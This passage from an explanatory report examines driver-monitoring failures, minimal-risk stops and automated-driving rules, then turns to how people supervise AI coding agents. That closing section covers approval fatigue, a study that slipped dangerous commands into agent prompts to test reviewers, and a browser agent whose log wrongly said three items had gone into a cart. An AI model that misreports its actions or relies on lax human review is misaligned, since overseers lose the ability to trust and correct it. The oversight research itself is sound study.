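| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Console | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
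| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Console | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

Ford's timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the console, but the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger a warning. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could avoid warnings for an entire trip by repeatedly looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds, which would mean looking away 96% of the time.

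Euro NCAP also has a rule for repeated glances away from the road. As the NTSB describes it, a car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. If a driver kept repeating the San Antonio pattern, this rule would trigger a warning after 12.4 seconds.

However, it might not have prevented this crash. The driver looked away for only four of the final five seconds, so whether another warning would have come in time depends on where he looked before that. He had received a warning eight seconds before impact, after looking away for at least five seconds. If he then watched the road for two seconds, the count would have restarted and no further warning would have come in time. If he didn't, a warning could have come several seconds before impact or too late to help, depending on glances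 the system did not record.

He had also received a warning 29 seconds before impact, so a third might only have made him look up briefly again. Mueller and colleagues suggest that systems could factor in how often a driver has triggered warnings on the same trip. Such a system might have escalated faster or withdrawn the automation after the second warning.

### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone. Yet the monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward, holding a partly visible rectangular object at the top of the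 steering wheel.

Investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at markers on and below the windshield, then at a phone he held at the top of the wheel. The system classed his gaze at the phone as attention to the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments.

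The camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It could estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but not whether the driver was looking at something half a metre or a hundred metres away. The reconstruction shows that the Philadelphia driver could have been reading her phone without getting a warning, but it doesn't prove that she was. Even with a better view of the phone, the system would not have dealt with the alcohol, because Ford did not design it to detect impairment.

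The two crashes reveal different weaknesses. In San Antonio, the camera tracked the driver's gaze correctly, but the rule for inattention was too lenient. In Philadelphia, if the driver was looking at her phone, the measurement was wrong. Testing whether the software follows its rule would not have revealed either problem.

### Learning the timer

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

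| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders immediately reduced the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel, from 48% to 35%. Escalated reminders became 64% less common over the month. But first-stage reminders became 26% more common, and by week 4 drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the car before it escalated its reminders.

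This may still be an improvement. Suppose a hazard becomes visible seven seconds before a collision, and a driver who looks up needs three seconds to deal with it. A driver who looks away for 30 seconds would respond too late to any hazard that appears in the first 26. If the driver instead looks away six times for five seconds, only the first second of each glance away is dangerous, or six seconds in total. Breaking up long lapses can therefore reduce risk even if drivers spend as much time looking away. However, Mueller and colleagues examined behavior only around the reminders, so they can't say whether total inattention rose or fell.

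The study had no comparison group without reminders, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch the system back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. For a few drivers, then, warnings alone are probably not enough.

The reminders also had drawbacks. The first stage appeared only on the central display, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% before the reminder to 56% during it. In about half of the first-stage cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel, but the sensor had not registered enough force.

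False alarms matter because they can lead people to turn a monitor off. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars whose camera also watches the driver during manual driving. Among those who used the system, 64% said it made them safer drivers. Of the owners surveyed, 4% had switched it off in their profile settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. But only 1.7% of the invited owners took part, and they may have liked the system more than those who did not.

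Nine percent of users said the system had failed to alert them when it could have. This is weak evidence of its true miss rate, because a driver absorbed in a phone is unlikely to notice that no warning came. Cox and colleagues point out that reducing misses tends to increase false alarms.

### Rules in Europe, ratings in America

Five seconds is a long time for a driver to look away from the road. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Current rules and ratings differ in how much inattention they allow and in whether carmakers have to comply.

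| | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Approval rules for driver assistance, in force since September 2024 | Includes detection of driver disengagement |
| EU distraction warnings | Mandatory for new models since 2024 and all new vehicles since July 2026 | Gaze, in both manual driving and partial automation |
| Euro NCAP | Condition for a top safety rating | A three-second look away, accumulated glances, and phone use, including near the top of the wheel |
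| IIHS | Voluntary US rating, with a test protocol since March 2024 | Eye and head tracking, a phone-like object in the hand, and tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
| US federal rules | No performance standard | |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to clarify how systems assess whether a driver is visually engaged. A UN working party has also adopted draft amendments that strengthen monitoring and extend hands-off driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If regulators allow more hands-off driving because monitoring has improved, the extra hands-off driving may offset some of the safety gained.

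In the United States, the NTSB recommended in 2020 that NHTSA and SAE International develop a performance standard for monitors. NHTSA continued its research, but SAE did not respond. In March 2026, the NTSB called on NHTSA to require monitors that detect accumulated glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. The NTSB also noted that IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other carmakers' systems. A good rating therefore shows that a system compares well with its competitors, which may all share the same weakness.

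### Asleep in a moving Tesla

In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. In April 2024, NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. Mueller and colleagues studied cars running software from before the recall, so their results don't show whether the remedy works.

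The dispute resumed in September 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked whether NHTSA knew about such videos and whether it had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. Tesla has said its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

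The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, because nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed. Some drivers may have been pretending, and in other videos the car may have responded after the clip ended. But if even a few videos show people really asleep for minutes while the automation keeps driving, the monitor cannot detect every sleeping driver. Krishnamoorthi's questions about hats and blocked cameras are useful because a test could answer them.

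Public evidence could also settle part of the argument about driver monitors. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Europe had already approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. Outsiders can't check a monitor's claimed miss rate without knowing which drivers and conditions the tests included.

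The EU requires drowsiness warnings as well as distraction warnings, but the drowsiness warnings may not help much while the automation is steering. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* explains that many drowsiness systems rely mainly on the driver's steering patterns. These systems have little to analyze when the driver isn't steering. Ford's drowsiness feature, for example, works only when the driver steers by hand.

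### What a proof needs from a monitor

Let *a* be the share of automation failures that occur while the driver is not watching the road. The monitor misses this inattention with probability *m*. If it detects the inattention, the car responds, but harm still follows with probability *r*. Let *u* be the chance that a driver who is watching fails to prevent harm, and *v* the same chance for a driver who is not watching and whom the monitor has missed. The overall chance of no rescue is then:

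*q* = (1 − *a*)*u* + *a*(*mv* + (1 − *m*)*r*)

In the table, *a* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.8. Apart from the 28% taken from the Swedish crashes, the figures are invented.

| | *m* | *r* | *u* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | – | 0.02 | 17.6% |
| Effective monitor | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.1% |
| Monitor misses half of all inattention | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 10.1% |
| Car's response often fails | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 12.2% |
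| Watching drivers often fail | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 24.9% |

The last case with a monitor is worse than the first case without one, because most failures in this example occur while the driver is watching, and the monitor does not prevent those. A proof therefore needs an upper bound on *m*, evidence that the state the monitor measures predicts a successful takeover, and a response that keeps *r* low.

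Bounding *m* looks the most achievable. By the formula used earlier for controllability tests, a company could show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of inattentive drivers if the monitor detected inattention in all of 299 independent cases. But those cases would have to represent what owners actually do. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the system failed to detect inattention with the phone in either position, so the miss rate depends heavily on how many drivers hold a phone there, and drivers may learn that doing so avoids detection. Night driving and sunglasses also make measurement harder. They were among the reasons Mueller and colleagues could not code drivers' glances on video for about a third of first-stage reminders, although a production system with an infrared camera might do better.

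Linking the measured state to takeover success is much harder. *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 simulator study with 38 drivers, measured heart rate, skin conductance and blood flow in the front of the brain. The drivers had a conversation, did a memory exercise or had no extra task before the car asked them to take over. Maneuvers around a pedestrian lasted about 15 seconds, roughly 6.5 seconds longer than those around a crashed car, while the extra tasks had no significant effect on maneuver time. In this experiment, the type of hazard would have predicted the takeover better than what the driver had been doing.

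The study is not strong evidence against monitoring gaze, since both tasks left the drivers' eyes free. It also excluded trials in which the driver made no identifiable attempt to take control, so it can't show how often a driver who seems ready will fail to respond. Feng says future evaluations should examine such false predictions of readiness alongside average accuracy.

Feng also warns that a car's prompts change the behavior its monitor measures. A driver who looks up unprompted may have noticed something, while one who looks up after a chime may only be trying to stop it. A model trained on unprompted glances could overestimate how ready the prompted driver is. Feng therefore recommends testing such models with new kinds of prompts as well as with new drivers. Until researchers have done this, a monitor provides much better evidence of where drivers are looking than of whether they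 will avoid a crash.

The car's response depends less on inferring the driver's mental state, but slowing down is risky too, because a Mach-E that stops on a motorway after its driver ignores every warning could be almost as exposed as the Honda in San Antonio was.

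## Can the machine stop safely without the human?

When a driver doesn't respond, or the automation can't continue, the car can try to stop by itself. Engineers call this a minimal risk maneuver, and its end state a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The aim is to stop as safely as the situation allows, which may not be as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for instance by stopping in its lane.

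### Choosing a place to stop

| Where the car stops | What it must still be able to do | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake, and steer on bends | Traffic from behind |
| On the shoulder | Also check behind it and change lanes | The lane changes, then passing traffic |
| At a planned place, such as a parking spot | Drive almost normally, perhaps for minutes | Another fault on the way |

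The best way to stop depends on the fault and the surroundings. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop at once.

ISO 23793-1 sets requirements only for the two simplest types of stop, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. On a bend, a straight stop can take a car out of its lane. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h travels 96 metres before it stops. If it goes straight where the road bends with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up about 4.7 metres to the side, more than a typical lane's width. A second part of the standard will cover shoulder stops, but ISO had taken it no further than registering the project in August 2024, according to a national standards listing.

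### A proof without the driver

The roadworks proof relied on the driver braking within four seconds. If the car can brake by itself, the proof relies instead on what the car can still do after a fault. The table shows how long a car at 100 km/h, with roadworks 194 metres ahead, could wait for its driver before it had to start braking.

| Braking still available | Distance needed to stop | Longest possible wait |
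|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 64 m | 4.7 s |
| 4 m/s² | 96 m | 3.5 s |
| 3 m/s² | 129 m | 2.4 s |
| 2 m/s² | 193 m | Less than 0.1 s |

A car that might lose two-thirds of its braking power must therefore leave enough room to stop with the remaining third. Engineers can extend this reasoning to a whole trip by induction, without assuming that anyone is paying attention. Suppose the car has a clear path on which it could stop after any single fault on a list. A moment later, it looks for another such path. If it finds one, it drives on. Otherwise, it follows the old path to a stop.

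Stopping safely without the human depends on the list of faults being complete and on the car detecting a fault when one occurs. ISO 23793-1 doesn't cover fault detection or the decision to start a maneuver, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers. If a failure disables the automated driving system itself, a separate vehicle function has to stop the car, which ISO calls a failure mitigation strategy.

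The proof also assumes the driver does nothing. A driver who wakes up, grabs the wheel and steers into the next lane can still cause a crash, so the car needs a rule for when to give the driver control.

### From takeover request to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which let the driver look away on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes. The systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver.

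The sequence starts with a takeover request. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can stop before the event if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. It also suspends films and other entertainment on its own screens.

During the transition period, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more urgent and add a signal the driver can feel, such as vibration. If the driver takes the wheel, the car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for instance from their gaze. The driver can also switch the system off by steering deliberately, or by braking while holding the wheel.

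If the driver still hasn't taken over, the minimal risk maneuver begins no sooner than ten seconds after the takeover request. By the earlier estimate, nearly 1% of drivers who had been reading would not have acted by then. The car switches on its hazard lights and is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, and changes lanes only if doing so reduces the risk. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

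At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The table compares these distances with how far ahead the regulation requires the sensors to recognize objects.

| Speed | Travelled in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
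| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

A car that stays at 130 km/h during the transition must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before a planned exit. It can do this because the exit's location is known from the start of the trip.

### Hazards that leave no room

A car travelling at 130 km/h with the minimum sensor range would reach a newly detected obstacle in about 4.2 seconds without braking. Braking at 4 m/s² would not stop it in time, even if it started immediately. At 5 m/s² it would stop in 130 metres, so it could wait about half a second before braking.

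The regulation therefore requires the car itself to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates, without relying on the ten-second sequence. When avoiding a collision takes braking of 5 m/s² or more, the car performs an emergency maneuver, with full braking if necessary, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over.

A slower vehicle cutting in can leave even less time. If that vehicle holds its speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. While the car brakes at 6 m/s² to match the slower vehicle's speed, the gap shrinks by *v*²/12 metres, equivalent to *v*/12 seconds of travel at the initial speed difference. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for delay. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The rule applies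 only if the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Below the threshold, the regulation treats a crash as potentially unavoidable.

Severe faults are harder to cover. After a sudden loss of tire pressure or a brake failure, the car may start its minimal risk maneuver immediately. But under the regulation, a system that can no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure should aim to enable a safe return of control to the driver. In the worst failures, a driver who has been watching a film may still have to take over.

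### Stopping in front of other people

Even if the car can stop without its own driver, a proof that it stops safely still depends on the drivers behind it. Consider two cars travelling at 130 km/h, where the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds after the car in front starts braking, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid hitting it. At 8 m/s², the gap must be about 81 metres. The limit of 4 m/s² therefore gives following drivers a much better chance of avoiding a collision.

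A lane change requires assumptions about other drivers too. If the car detects no vehicle behind it in the next traffic lane, Regulation 157 makes it assume that one is approaching just beyond its sensor range, at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit. The car should aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

Once the car has stopped in a live lane, every approaching driver has to notice it. Some may be relying on automation that won't brake for it. The driver of the Ford in the San Antonio crash, for example, was using cruise control that did not slow for stationary vehicles at the speed the car was traveling.

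*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths that Electrek matched to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and a truck knocked it into a second truck. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Both reports listed driver assistance as verified engaged and the car's speed as zero.

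Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the field on the system's operating area. Without them, outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped. The software might have been responding to an unresponsive driver, a fault or an obstacle that wasn't there, and each would need a different fix. These were driver assistance systems, so the stops may not have been minimal risk maneuvers. But the crashes show that a stationary car with its automation on can be in great danger.

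Driving on to a safer place has its own risk. Suppose a damaged car would be stopped for ten minutes in a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, and each passing vehicle has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The total risk of being hit is about 0.17%. If the shoulder is 30 seconds away and perfectly safe, driving there is safer only if the car's risk of crashing on the way is below about 1 in 18,000 per second. These figures are invented, but a real system has to make a similar comparison, often when the extent of the damage is unknown.

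### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. One version is a global technical regulation, and the other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

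The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's own safety argument. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) says the global version requires a documented safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task, along with tests and monitoring after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a reading of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. This leaves room for many kinds of vehicle, but gives outsiders fewer numbers to check than Regulation 157 does.

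The rules also don't specify where the car must stop. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the text did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location. If that remains so, a car that stops in a live lane could meet the definition without its manufacturer having to report the location as a failure.

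GlobalAutoRegs summarizes an amendment proposed by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council that would require the car to end a handover and bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the user isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out. They also propose that a user should count as engaged only after responding appropriately to the transfer of control, so looking at the road would no longer be enough.

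### Cars with no driver to call on

Driverless fleets offer the most direct evidence that a car can work without a human fallback on board. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. No passenger had to be ready to take over, so passenger complacency can't erode this result.

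However, the figure covers the whole service and doesn't measure how safely the cars stop after a fault. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets. A car that can stop safely can still enter a closed road if it doesn't recognize that it should stop.

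People still help these cars from a distance. Britain has proposed sorting remote support into four categories, as GlobalAutoRegs reports:

| Type of support | What the remote person does |
|---|---|
| Termination | Disables the automated driving feature |
| Fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them |
| Assistance | Gives information while the automation drives |
| Driving | Drives the vehicle |

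Remote driving brings back the problem of takeover time and adds a communication delay. Remote assistance is easier to fit into a safety argument if the car can wait safely for an answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, follows this approach. A remote operator may request a stop or approve a maneuver the car proposes while stationary, but may not drive the car. After a minimal risk maneuver, the operator may also request that the car move itself to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. A slow answer then leaves the car in a bad place for longer, and a wrong answer could still send it into danger.

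The EU has been most willing to expand driverless operation where stopping is easy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited production for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

### The uncertain market for Level 3

Conditional automation is expensive because the manufacturer has to build a car that can stop itself and also manage the handover to a driver. Honda leased a small number of Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022. But in August 2025, Reuters reported that Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 program because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was pausing its system, also because of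 cost and weak demand. Mercedes has since promoted the Level 2 city system described earlier.

China may be moving the other way. Volkswagen plans a Level 3 launch there, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with stronger requirements for user training and information to help prevent misuse.

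## Do people who supervise AI agents adapt in the same way?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending email. Programmers are among the heaviest users. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, sampled agent actions from its business customers for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that nearly half were for software engineering.

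People can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance, by interrupting when something looks wrong, or by reviewing the finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand and plan the work with the agent. An approval prompt resembles a takeover request, but it has no time budget because the agent waits for an answer. Interrupting is more like supervising a Level 2 car, because the person has to notice the problem unprompted.

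### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it), and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

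The first trend looks like complacency, but Anthropic thinks the two trends together show people changing how they supervise, from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, because someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt.

But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, because they also use automatic approval more often. Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If sessions are equally long, increasing the share with automatic approval from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% without anyone watching more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.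 To tell whether experienced users supervise more closely, researchers would need to know how often new and experienced users stop a harmful action.

Practitioners' accounts suggest complacency, or at least fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time, sometimes under deadline pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% reported often approving at least one type of action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. However, the survey relied on volunteers' self-reports and did not follow anyone over time.

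### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They may be saving their attention for plans, where it makes more difference.

To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

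| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table also suggests how much a person would add as a backup to auto mode. If the testers' errors were independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught six. The number is small, but it fits the earlier warning that human and machine failure rates don't simply multiply.

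These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. Even so, real users could do much better than a 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

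If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may then have to judge a series of suspicious actions after seeing no prompts for hours.

More attention would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give users the information they needed to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in that file.

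### Busy reviewers who miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 Python users each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The experimenters had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

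Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could have exposed this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero.

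A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved only six people. By contrast, an early failure in the life-support experiment improved checking for the whole two hours. Participants also resolved more silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, so specific feedback may work better than a failed check.

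Driver monitoring might not work well if adapted for people who supervise AI agents. Gaze did not reliably distinguish people who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it. People who fixed one spent less of their time typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so software that treated inactivity as inattention could have warned the most careful reviewers.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In a first study, one of 12 participants asked for a pizza, read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their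 accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Medical experiments show how much wrong advice can sway people who know their subject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

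| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct advice may have raised the figures in the first column, in which case the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that avoids this problem by comparing people with their own baseline. Wrong AI advice still reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

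Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% used it. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

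These experiments support the view that people defer to automated advice, but they don't show that deference grows with use. They also concern advice on a single case, where the professional can look at the same evidence as the software. Someone reviewing an agent's work may first have to find out what the agent did.

### Learning less while the agent works

The Polish endoscopists were already skilled when detection software arrived, but many programmers now learn new tools with AI help from the start. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers did two coding tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, one group with an AI assistant and the other without. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in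 code, a skill that supervisors of coding agents especially need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Twelve participants who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40%, while another 12, who used it partly or only to understand the material, averaged 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn from the start.

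Other experiments disagree about the average effect, but their results also varied with how people used the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, cites a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week, but people who had used the assistant to generate text lost theirs once they no longer had access. Trials with 1,222 participants in total found harm of about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

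Longer-term evidence is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower skill growth, except among users who had made the rosters of elite contests. The study was observational, so other differences between users could explain the result.

People with weaker programming skills probably supervise agents less well. In the silent-defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

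### More time, but much more to check

A driver may have seven seconds to respond, whereas a programmer can often leave an agent's code overnight before deciding whether to use it. Mistakes can often be undone, too. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, though it relied on its own model to judge each action in isolation.

The extra time helps less if there is too much to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user prompt led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, while the median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the mismatch, but 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed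 that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Experts are best able to check an agent's work, but they also have more to check, because their prompts produced about five times as much text as novices' prompts.

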